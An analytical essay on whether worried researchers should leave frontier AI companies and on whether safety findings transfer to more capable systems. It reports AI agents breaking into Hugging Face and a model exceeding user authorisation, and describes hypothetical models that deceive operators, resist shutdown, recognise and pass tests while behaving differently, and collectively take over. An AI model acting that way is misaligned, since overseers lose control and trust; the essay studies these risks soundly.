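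If 30 average researchers in a field of 600 stop work, the field loses 5 percent of its people and, by assumption, 5 percent of its output. At a growth rate of 21 percent a year, it takes a little over three months to get back to 600 people. If those 30 instead produce a fifth of the field's output, the remaining 80 percent has to grow by a quarter, which takes 14 months. A field that loses a share *L* of its output and grows at a yearly rate *g* needs ln(1/(1 − *L*)) / ln(1 + *g*) years to recover.

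A fifth may be too high an estimate of the 30 researchers' share of the output. It would be four times their share by headcount, while the dismissed German mathematicians had produced about 2.6 times theirs, measured in citation-weighted papers. At the German ratio, the 30 researchers would account for about 13 percent of the output, and recovery would take nine months. The growth rate is also uncertain, probably between 21 and 26 percent.

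| Yearly growth | 30 average researchers (5% of output) | 30 as productive as the dismissed mathematicians (13%) | 30 who produce a fifth of the output (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 21% | 3 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 26% | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |

The field's annual growth rate of 21 percent already accounts for past departures, but if a further 5 percent of researchers gave up research every year, growth would fall to about 15 percent. After five years the field would have about 1,200 researchers instead of nearly 1,560. Growth could also slow after a single wave of departures if the people who left had been training newcomers.

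Recovery looks much faster if we count papers instead of people. If output doubled every year, as the number of conference papers did, the field would replace a lost fifth of it in four months. But most of the new papers are about attacking and restraining current chatbots, so they would not replace the work of someone who studied scheming. The example also assumes that newcomers are as good as the average researcher and the people who stay work as well as before. If half of the remaining researchers had collaborated closely with the 30 who left and lost 8 percent of their output, as the coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* did, recovery would take nearly 17 months instead of 14.

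Recovery here means only that the field produces as much as it did before the loss. Without the loss, it would have grown in the meantime, so it stays 14 months behind unless it later grows faster than expected. A 14-month delay would hardly matter in academic biology, but it matters more in AI, where the best models' time horizon at least quadrupled in less than a year.

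## What leaving and staying do to the companies and to public debate

Besides the loss of research, a resignation slightly changes the company's staff and may let the public learn why somebody left. People who think AI could be catastrophic disagree sharply about whether these other effects do more good than harm.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued for leaving in an open letter to AI researchers in October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with releasing the next model. But he said he wasn't judging the people who stay, and granted that they have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

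Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic. In the same reply to Jacob Coxon in which he admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence, he said that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic was trying its best. According to The Next Web, he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Bengio and Hubinger agree on a good deal, but they differ on what a worried employee can achieve inside a company that creates the risk.

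### Who remains when the most worried leave

Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, because the remaining atoms are slower on average. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that something similar happens to a cult after a failed prophecy. The members with the most doubts leave first, so the average member becomes more fanatical even if nobody changes their mind. The remaining doubters then have fewer allies and more reason to leave.

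At an AI company, the doubters are the people who think continuing is too dangerous. Suppose that ten of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, 30 put it at 20 percent and 60 put it at 2 percent. The ten most worried leave, and later half of the middle group follows.

| Researchers still at the company | Average estimate | Number whose estimate is above 10 percent |
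|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 12.2% | 40 |
| 90, after the ten most worried leave | 8.0% | 30 |
| 75, after half of the middle group leaves | 5.6% | 15 |

The company has lost a quarter of its researchers, but the average estimate has fallen by more than half. The last column probably matters more than the average, because managers are more likely to delay a release when many people object. If 20 people must object to get a delay, the worried researchers could still get one after the first wave of resignations but not after the second.

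Nothing on this scale has happened across the industry. If ten signers of the petition on pacing AI development resigned, signers' share of staff at frontier companies would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. But a single team can lose the members most worried about AI risk within weeks, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did in 2024.

Many researchers who leave go to another AI company. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the number of worried researchers in the industry stayed the same. But where they work still matters if the least careful company determines how much danger everyone faces. Some people who advise researchers on these decisions therefore consider how many safety staff a company already has. They usually advise against leaving a company that has very few, but think one more person matters less at Anthropic, where many others would press for reasonable precautions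 anyway.

The selection argument assumes that people who stay remain as worried as they were. Bengio doubts this, based on his own experience. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and told himself that others would fix any catastrophic risk in time. Money can have the same effect. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic's stock-market listing turned many of its employees into millionaires and some into billionaires. If five years at a company lower a researcher's estimate of the risk from 50 percent to 20, the company ends up with much the same person as if the researcher had left and someone from the middle group had taken over.

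Working inside a company could also push beliefs the other way. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that many staff at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with "a religious energy" and have lost touch with outside opinion. He thinks this leads them to overestimate how quickly AI will improve itself. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. Someone who shares his view would worry less about losing the most alarmed employees.

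### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. When a state school gets worse, the parents who would complain most effectively may move their children to a private school, so the state school receives fewer complaints as it declines. But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, because managers listen to complaints partly out of fear that the complainers will leave.

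A researcher has the most influence while they could easily leave but haven't, because once they leave they can no longer threaten to.

Threats to quit can be very powerful at AI companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He was chief executive again within five days. Almost everyone had signed, including the people who built the models, and a company can't train a model without them. A threat from safety researchers alone is much weaker, because the company can keep training models after they leave. The employees were also trying to get their chief executive back, so the episode is little evidence of whether they would take the same risk to delay a product.

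Wiblin thinks the companies' fear of losing staff gives critics real power, and describes a recent case at Anthropic. The company had privately circulated a draft federal law that would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary brought a detailed case to one court in Washington. Any order would lapse after 45 days. Critics attacked the draft online when they learned of it. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin doesn't think the promised changes go far enough, and he urges Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure. The criticism evidently had some effect, but much of it came from outside the company, and Anthropic's secrecy had made it hard for employees to object.

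In February 2026, Anthropic's large safety staff also did not prevent the company from dropping its responsible scaling policy's commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees opposed the change, or whether the change would have gone further without them.

Speaking up can be risky too. OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni a few weeks after Coxon resigned. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three feared the company's statements about the firings had discouraged former colleagues from disagreeing openly. The firings could deter people even if, as OpenAI insists, they had nothing to do with safety concerns, because employees can't tell how to avoid being fired themselves. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian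 Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Wang told those still at the company that "you could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

Many people who stay don't speak up. Hirschman thought this was a particular danger in organisations that can harm everyone, because leaving doesn't protect anyone from the harm. The worse such an organisation behaves, the more important it seems to stay and prevent something worse still. Bengio's letter includes Coxon's account of this attitude among his former colleagues, many of whom had accepted that the race would happen and decided to concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. They may do useful safety research, but they don't add to the pressure that Wiblin describes. The argument from influence supports staying only for people who are willing to object and will be heard.

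### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence that safety work inside a company can matter comes from OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised it to do.

For this to happen, somebody at OpenAI had to build a test that could catch the fault, run it before the release and report a result that managers didn't want. Outside testers might have found the same fault, but they often get only a few days with a new model. If everyone at OpenAI who could do this work had left over the summer, the company might well have released the model.

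It is less clear that careful researchers caused the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company already faced public alarm, so even executives who cared only about lawsuits and customers had good reason to hold back a model that exceeded its permissions. The decision also came about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, which had made another scandal more damaging. Work inside the company and pressure from outside may both have been necessary, since bad test results are easier to ignore when nobody outside is watching, and public pressure alone could not have revealed this fault.

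Shelving one model did not stop OpenAI from working on others. Jasper Jackson argued in the newsletter Transformer that scrapping the model looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. The testers could report their findings, but the company's executives remained free to release the model anyway.

### Who fills the post

Anyone considering resigning has to ask who would replace them. *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees to quit. One commenter, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 percent, gave the usual reply that worried capability researchers should stay because their replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. The commenter also thought it would be better to have worried people there when employees try to persuade their bosses to pause.

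The first half of this argument is plausible for an ordinary capability researcher. If a company takes six months to fill the post and the replacement is 95 percent as productive, it gets about 2.4 person-years of work over three years instead of 3. That is a loss of 21 percent, mostly from the six-month vacancy. For a company with 100 capability researchers, it is about 0.2 percent of their total work. One ordinary resignation hardly slows capability research, so if the commenter is right about the successor's attitude, the lost influence could easily matter more.

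The person who replaces a careful researcher may not care much less about safety. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, mostly academics without ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. A company that hired at random from this group would often get someone fairly worried, but the most worried are less likely to apply. Every careful researcher who refuses to join makes the pool of applicants a little less cautious, so people who never worked at a company can still affect the views of its staff.

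The comparison with a successor also leaves out what the leaver does next. Defenders of staying argue that if many careful researchers had quit years ago, the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 might have happened roughly a year later, but at companies whose remaining staff cared little about safety and would have disclosed less. Critics reply that those researchers would have used the extra time to put pressure on the companies from outside. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who probably had more influence as head of the AI Futures Project than he would have had as one of thousands of OpenAI employees. Whether leaving or staying works better depends on the person and on how willing the company still is to listen.

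In a few jobs, who is hired could make a big difference. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from a major funder of AI safety to a job helping to design Claude's character. The work directly affects how a widely used model behaves, and there are very few jobs like it outside the companies. But the argument that a careful person should take such a job before someone else does holds only if the job reduces risk and the person could not do more good elsewhere.

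Researchers are harder to replace when many leave at once. A company can fill one post in six months, but it couldn't replace several hundred experienced researchers that quickly, because there aren't enough of them. Some capability researchers say they would probably quit if they expected large numbers at rival companies to do the same. Each may be right that leaving alone would achieve little, even if all of them leaving together would slow the race considerably.

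### Do safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible?

Critics also accuse safety staff of making companies look more respectable than they are. In their view, a well-known safety team reassures politicians, attracts idealistic engineers and helps a company justify building systems it can't control. Bengio told CBS News that even people who work on safety at these companies are "in some ways" contributing to the danger.

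Critics think the silence of safety staff makes this worse. A politician who hears alignment researchers talk cheerfully about their technical work, but never hears them say that the race should stop, may assume they have the danger under control. Some of those researchers would welcome a worldwide halt, but if they said so in interviews, their employer might stop letting them give any. Some think it is reasonable to accept this restriction in exchange for influence over the company's models.

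Hubinger's reply to Coxon is a good counterexample to the charge that staff who stay lend their company respectability. Outsiders had been saying for years that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, and it was rarely news. When Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, admitted it, he made the company look less safe, and his statement had force because of his position. The charge fits staff who keep quiet much better than staff who speak as plainly as he did. The Next Web calls him the first senior person to put Anthropic's record so honestly, which implies that such plain speaking is rare.

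Cynics make the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction is marketing. They say customers will assume that a product powerful enough to kill everyone can also do ordinary work, and politicians may let only a few large companies build it. Alexander answers that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Coxon's resignation is even harder to explain as marketing, because he criticised both of his former employers and gave up his Anthropic shares.

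The most ambitious defence of staying relies on a careful company's lead over its rivals for safety. Scott Alexander defended this idea in his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that worried employees should quit and tell the world why. In his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says Alexander wants to keep open an alternative called Plan C. Under Plan C, the more careful companies would race ahead of the others, build a very powerful system first, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up.

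Some invented numbers help show what Plan C depends on. If a careful company stopped developing new models, its rivals might reach a dangerous level of capability in 36 months. If it races instead, it gets there in 27 months, but its progress speeds up the rivals, who need only 33. Safety researchers lose nine months of ordinary work and gain six months with the dangerous system itself. The plan helps if those six months are worth more than the nine, and if the company holds the system back for all six. Hubinger's admission is a reason to doubt the first condition, because extra time with a dangerous system is worth less to researchers who don't know what to do with it. Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic, in which safety measures that might threaten the company's lead face a very high bar, is a reason to doubt the second.

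Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to openly trying to dominate the technology, because in both cases people who think of themselves as the good guys build something dangerous as fast as they can. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who helps to build a thing that might kill everyone. They need a very good reason to continue, and the obvious first step is to stop. But Mowshowitz also points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, and that the two sides differ less in practice than they may appear to. If governments agreed on a pause, most of this argument would no longer matter.

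### Organised employees

Employees can also stay and bargain together. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is helping people at AI companies to organise, and its supporters don't think they need a formal union. Under American labour law, two or more employees who act together over their working conditions have some protection from being fired for it. A strike purely about human extinction would not have this protection, because extinction would affect AI workers no more than anyone else. But many safety demands also concern working conditions. Employees could ask for better protection for whistleblowers, more people on safety teams, or limits on automating AI research, since that automation would threaten their own jobs.

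Supporters of a strike expect the shortage of skilled researchers to protect employees better than the law does. A company that might have to pay tens of millions of dollars to replace one top researcher won't lightly dismiss a dozen. Strikers can also use their threat more than once, unlike employees who resign, because they offer to return if the company changes. Hirschman placed boycotts between exit and voice because boycotting customers make a similar offer.

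Employees of rival companies could make agreements that their executives would find much harder to arrange, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Suppose OpenAI's executives wanted a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and argued that Anthropic would build it anyway. OpenAI's employees could ask Anthropic's employees to promise to strike if Anthropic built it. If employees at both companies made this promise, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it. Such a deal between employees might also be on the edge of what the law allows, and Meta or Google DeepMind could still go ahead with the design.

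So far employees have mostly signed letters, with mixed results. In early 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government still declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called in the letter of 28 July for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training partly in response. The companies were also investigating models that had broken into other people's computers, and they would probably have paused something even without the letter.

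Organisers want employees to act quickly because they expect AI to take over much of the research, perhaps starting in 2027. The threat to strike would lose its force well before AI could replace every researcher, because a company that could manage with half of its researchers could keep working through a strike by the other half. Safety researchers already have the weakest position and would need capability researchers to join them.

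This leverage probably won't disappear for everyone at once. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at judging ideas, so people who mainly contribute judgement should stay hard to replace longer than people who mainly write code. That could change within a year or two, and forming an organisation that people trust enough to strike for may take as long.

### The public response of September 2026

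Coxon's resignation received far more attention than earlier ones, and within weeks the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development. People who favour leaving often cite this sequence. Mowshowitz wrote in a section heading of a reply to Alexander that quitting a major company while raising the alarm "obviously works".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
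| 28 July | More than 1,300 employees ask for tools to slow automated AI development |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the break-in |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; OpenAI briefs reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models |
| 9 September | Hubinger publicly agrees with Coxon about the danger |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for coordination to slow AI progress |
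| Late September | Altman and Amodei address the UN Security Council; OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but he may have begun it earlier. The employees, several of them at his own company, had already asked for something similar in July. The Hugging Face break-in could also have persuaded both Coxon to resign and Amodei to write. In that case, the essay would have appeared even if Coxon had stayed.

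Earlier events account for much of the attention the resignation received. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, admits that he didn't think much of the news at first, and says it became a huge national story in the wake of the Hugging Face breach. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. By September, the breach and OpenAI's mathematical results had made people more receptive. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to share his posts, but thinks nobody involved expected them to spread so far.

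Earlier resignations support Lambert's explanation. Journalists covered Mrinank Sharma's warning in February too, but no chief executive called for a slowdown that week. Sharma's letter was also vaguer than Coxon's posts, but the public mood surely explains much of the difference in response.

Most likely, the summer's incidents had already made public alarm probable, and Coxon made it come sooner and gave people a person to associate with it. Without him, it could easily have come weeks or months later. Speeding it up by even that much would still be a remarkable effect for one person, especially if the timing affected decisions such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the next person to resign shouldn't expect to have the same effect. Several researchers left soon after Coxon, mostly to much less attention, and Alberto says in *The Singularity Paradox* that many others have left the industry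 for the same reasons without the public hearing of them. Reporters prefer to write about people who move from one famous company to another.

Public debate changed more than the companies' research did. Bengio writes that Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches to his at the Security Council, but he thinks their actions don't match their words. Fortune reported in September that both men's companies were said to be working on more powerful models. The title of Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* sums up their position.

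Coxon had no safety research to give up. A safety researcher who followed his example would have to weigh a smaller chance of public influence against losing their research, or at least their access to the newest models.

### Working from outside

Yoshua Bengio is offering to employ researchers who leave and want to continue safety research. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. According to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), it has received 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over 200 million US dollars) from the governments of Canada and Germany. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

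LawZero's current funding is large for a non-profit but small compared with the companies' budgets. Anthropic may have spent more than that on computing for safety research in the first half of 2026 alone. But LawZero has no shareholders and no product to ship, so it can pursue research that a company might consider too slow or too unlikely to pay off.

Bengio compared AI training to driving when he explained LawZero's research to CBS News. In his comparison, developers now train AI as if they were paying drivers to arrive early and then putting speed detectors along the road. Drivers learn to slow down only near the detectors, and a clever driver might even hack them. LawZero wants to train systems that behave more like a driver who obeys the limit everywhere because he believes God is always watching. Nobody has yet shown that such training works on a frontier model.

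LawZero works outside the companies, but their timetable still constrains it. Bengio says the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and then the Hugging Face incident, made him expect serious trouble sooner. LawZero has shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect earlier. Nate Soares's warning about research whose steps must be done in sequence over many years also applies to LawZero, because a non-profit can run out of time too.

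Researchers who leave a company lose access to its unreleased models, and so lose the chance to find faults before the public is exposed to them. Those who study theory or openly available models can manage without this access, but those who test new models for dangerous behaviour or study how the newest ones reason lose much more. For this second group, Bengio's concession about information and resources is a strong reason to stay, provided the company acts on what they find.

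People who leave should be able to speak freely, but their contracts may prevent it. Under OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, people could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported on them. In a statement that appears in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said that nobody had ever risked losing vested shares for criticising it, but that it had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It said it was removing these clauses and promised not to enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

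Someone who still owns millions of dollars' worth of a company's stock may keep quiet even without a clause forbidding criticism, because they lose money if their criticism lowers the price. A stock-market listing reduces this conflict of interest for people who leave and sell their shares, but it also makes the shares of those who stay easier to value and harder to give up.

Researchers who leave are generally free to give their opinion of a company, but not to reveal the confidential results behind it. Coxon could say that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, but the public had to decide whether to believe him. Someone who wants to publish internal evidence needs to consult a lawyer first, ideally before resigning or complaining to a manager, because companies can check who opened a leaked document and how often.

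## Arguments about whether safety findings transfer to more capable systems

When researchers leave a frontier company, the findings they leave behind are about models that the company will soon replace. A small field can build up safety knowledge if those findings transfer, meaning they still hold on more capable systems, but safety researchers have to keep starting again if each new model makes most of them obsolete.

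### Facts, methods, tests and skills

Safety research produces training methods, tests, tools, and facts about models, and it builds researchers' skills. Any of these can become obsolete while the others stay useful.

Findings about particular models, such as the finding that the larger Gemini model was more sycophantic, will probably become outdated first. A training method can remain useful for longer. Constitutional AI, for example, might correct a new model's faults even if they differ from the old model's.

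If new models recognise a test for deception, a training method meant to prevent deception may still work, but researchers can no longer confirm that it does. It is less dangerous for the method to fail while the test still works, because researchers then learn of the failure.

Researchers' skills probably stay useful longest as models change. An interpretability researcher might discover that a new model represents deception quite differently from the old one, and still work out the new representation within weeks using the same software. But a tool for monitoring written reasoning is useless on a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

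People who disagree about transfer are often making different claims. Pessimists mostly mean that the good behaviour developers train into a model won't survive a large gain in ability, while optimists often mean that researchers will learn things from current models that help them train later ones. Both could be right, provided that developers get to retrain each new model before it does serious harm.

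### Four ways findings can fail

Some dangerous behaviour requires abilities that earlier models lacked. To deceive its developers strategically, a model has to detect that they are training it, work out what they want to see, and predict that good behaviour now will bring it more freedom later. Researchers who test a model that can't make that prediction will find no strategic deception, whatever the model's aims, and may credit their training method when the model only lacked the ability.

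Scott Alexander makes fun of relying on safety findings from less capable systems in *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, a parable about a writer who wants to solve AI problems as they arise. Decker asks a demon whether people will just obey the demons until they are strong enough to revolt. The demon beats him for thinking so and concludes that it has trained him not to want to revolt.

Training can also go wrong when human judges can no longer tell good output from bad. They then give high marks to whatever looks good, and the model learns to produce it. The model's scores may keep rising, so nobody notices that the method has stopped working.

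A model that recognises tests can pass them all and behave differently in real use. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Developers who train the model on the failures they find may make the problem worse, if the model learns to recognise tests better instead of behaving better.

Finally, a new architecture or training method can remove something that a safety method relied on, even if the models' aims have not changed. OpenAI's recent design change may have undermined the monitoring of written reasoning in this way. Companies can prevent this kind of failure by choosing another design, although they may have to give up some capability.

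### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work well far outside the situations it was trained in, but its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. It gave them hunger and a sex drive, which served that purpose well enough. Human intelligence later proved useful for things evolution had never selected for, such as flying to the Moon. People also came to understand genetic fitness and could have pursued it, but they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

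Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. It teaches them to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. When one system becomes far more capable, some of its training still works, so it doesn't fool itself into thinking that bad situations are unlikely. But it no longer accepts shutdown, and it will deceive its operators if that helps it avoid being shut down.

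Soares attributes the difference to what is useful to a capable system. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so many kinds of training push a system towards them. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its developers' goals, because it can reason equally well in pursuit of other goals. Being switched off would interfere with nearly every goal, so a system that reasons better has a stronger incentive to resist it. All of this can happen without the system improving itself, as long as it becomes general enough to be dangerous.

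In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks evolution is a weak analogy for training AI. He prefers animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what a model becomes. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), they would probably have succeeded across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, he thinks it might work far beyond that range, though he expects it would eventually break down.

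Some people argue, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. A system that learns on its own for years is more like humanity after evolution, while one that developers inspect and retrain every few months is more like livestock. The reviewer is still mostly pessimistic. Companies have a commercial reason to let AI work alone for longer, which would make Soares's analogy to human evolution fit better over time.

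### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, the first time people run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. He expects that people could solve alignment in a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, but they couldn't learn from a failure that killed everyone.

He also expects many things to change at once when AI becomes that capable. Suppose a safety plan relies on six assumptions about how models behave, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of still holding in the dangerous system. The chance that all six hold is about 53 percent.

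Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into a time before AI could defeat humanity and a time after. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, adds that if an AI builds smarter successors, their internals will probably differ from those of the AI that researchers studied. To apply their findings to the successors, researchers would have to rely on "an untested theory of how minds change". The first real test of that theory would come when an AI had the opportunity to betray people.

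Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but rejects the claim that researchers can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of blurring the two claims. This is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems. They disagree about how much of it will still apply to more capable ones. Christiano thinks the irreversibility of failure mainly makes the problem harder for institutions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late.

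Joe Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. For example, they landed on the Moon after practising in situations that were similar enough but less dangerous. Even drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because the water could be poisoned. If AI is alarming, it is because failure seems fairly likely and safe rehearsals may not be similar enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate that it is more than 98 percent likely.

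People might also avoid some kinds of critical try. Carlsmith thinks they should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over the world, for example by keeping power widely distributed and improving defences. Preventing a group of AIs from being able to take over together would be harder, because people may need powerful AIs to guard against other powerful AIs, and the guards could join in. AIs could also overwhelm humanity without coordinating if many of them sought power at about the same time, perhaps during a war. If they did so over a longer period, people would have more time to notice and recover.

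### Small steps

The argument from continuity is that each generation of AI resembles the last, so findings never have to transfer very far. Christiano sees no reason to expect a single large jump from safe systems to dangerous ones, because developers keep training models as they gradually become more capable. He also doubts that models will hide what they can do, since training selects for impressive results. He expects people to have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology.

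Suppose a dangerous system would be 100 times as capable as today's, by some sensible measure. If developers got there in ten equal steps, each system would be about 1.6 times as capable as the one before. A safety method would have to keep working through ten 1.6-fold increases, with a chance to adjust it after each, rather than one hundredfold increase. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) finds no evidence in experience with AI so far of a single threshold beyond which everything is lost.

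Even small steps in ability can produce a large change in what an AI can get away with. An unaligned AI has a good reason to behave well if it would lose a conflict with humanity, but a slightly stronger AI that would win no longer has that reason. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a company that aligns an AI just below the dangerous level. The next system still has to work the first time. However, humanity would get no warning only if all the weaker AIs judged their chances well and waited. Some would presumably try to take over too early, and researchers could learn from catching them, as Carlsmith suggests.

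Gradual progress can also be fast. Christiano thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. If ten successive systems arrived over ten months instead of ten years, researchers would have a month to study each one instead of a year.

### Supervisors that improve too

Some safety methods may depend on the gap in capability between a supervisor and the system it supervises, rather than on how capable either is. Christiano doubts that any fixed reward would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as it could. He is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter along with the AI in training. The AI would then always be judged by a slightly less capable system. Researchers can already study similar arrangements with pairs of weaker models, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

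Christiano's other reason for optimism is that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. This is true of mathematical proofs in a formal language but less clearly true of alignment research, where, as Bowkis and colleagues argued, reviewers can approve work that is systematically wrong. A constant gap in capability between model and judge may not be enough either. A weak model can't scheme against an even weaker judge, so experiments on such pairs can't show whether an oversight method would still work against a model that schemes.

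### Aligning the next generation

If researchers can align one AI, it might help align its successor, which could then help with the next, with the hope that alignment improves along the way. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's original argument, which is about corrigible AIs. An AI that has learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences might pass the distortion on to its successors. But a corrigible AI would rather build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly.

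Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* extends this idea and considers handing nearly all safety research and strategy to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires. The hope is that these AIs start within a "Basin of Good Deference", where each generation makes the next more aligned and wiser. The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but worries that it may be very hard to reach. The author guesses that after a good start, such AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other dangers. However, the author mostly assumes that the first AIs aren't scheming, and scheming is a large part of the problem.

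These handovers have to be very reliable because the risk of failure accumulates. If each one independently has a 0.95 probability of preserving alignment, the probability that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Dividing the same progress into 20 smaller handovers doesn't help by itself. If each is half as risky, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.975²⁰, which is still about 0.60.

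Finding and correcting errors between generations helps much more. If people or the older AI fix a share *r* of failures before the next handover, the probability that each handover ends well is 0.95 + 0.05*r*.

| Share of failures repaired in time | Chance that one handover ends well | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.5% | 78% |
| 80 percent | 99% | 90% |
| 90 percent | 99.5% | 95% |

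The share of failures that people could repair would probably fall, because later systems would be harder to check and better at hiding their faults. If the share were 90 percent at the first handover and fell by ten percentage points at each one after that, the chance of ten successes would be 76 percent.

The failures may not be independent either. If there is a 5 percent chance that the whole approach is flawed, and it otherwise always works, there is a 95 percent chance that all ten handovers succeed. But a flaw shared by every generation would be harder to find, since the AI doing the checking would have it too.

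Alignment can also be a matter of degree. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI which only has to follow instructions safely can tolerate more error in its motives than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Safety across generations then depends on whether inherited errors shrink or grow, and a basin of attraction around alignment exists only if they shrink. If each handover adds one unit of misalignment and each generation removes half of what it inherits, the total never rises above two units. If each generation instead makes the inherited part a fifth worse, the total reaches about 26 units after ten handovers.

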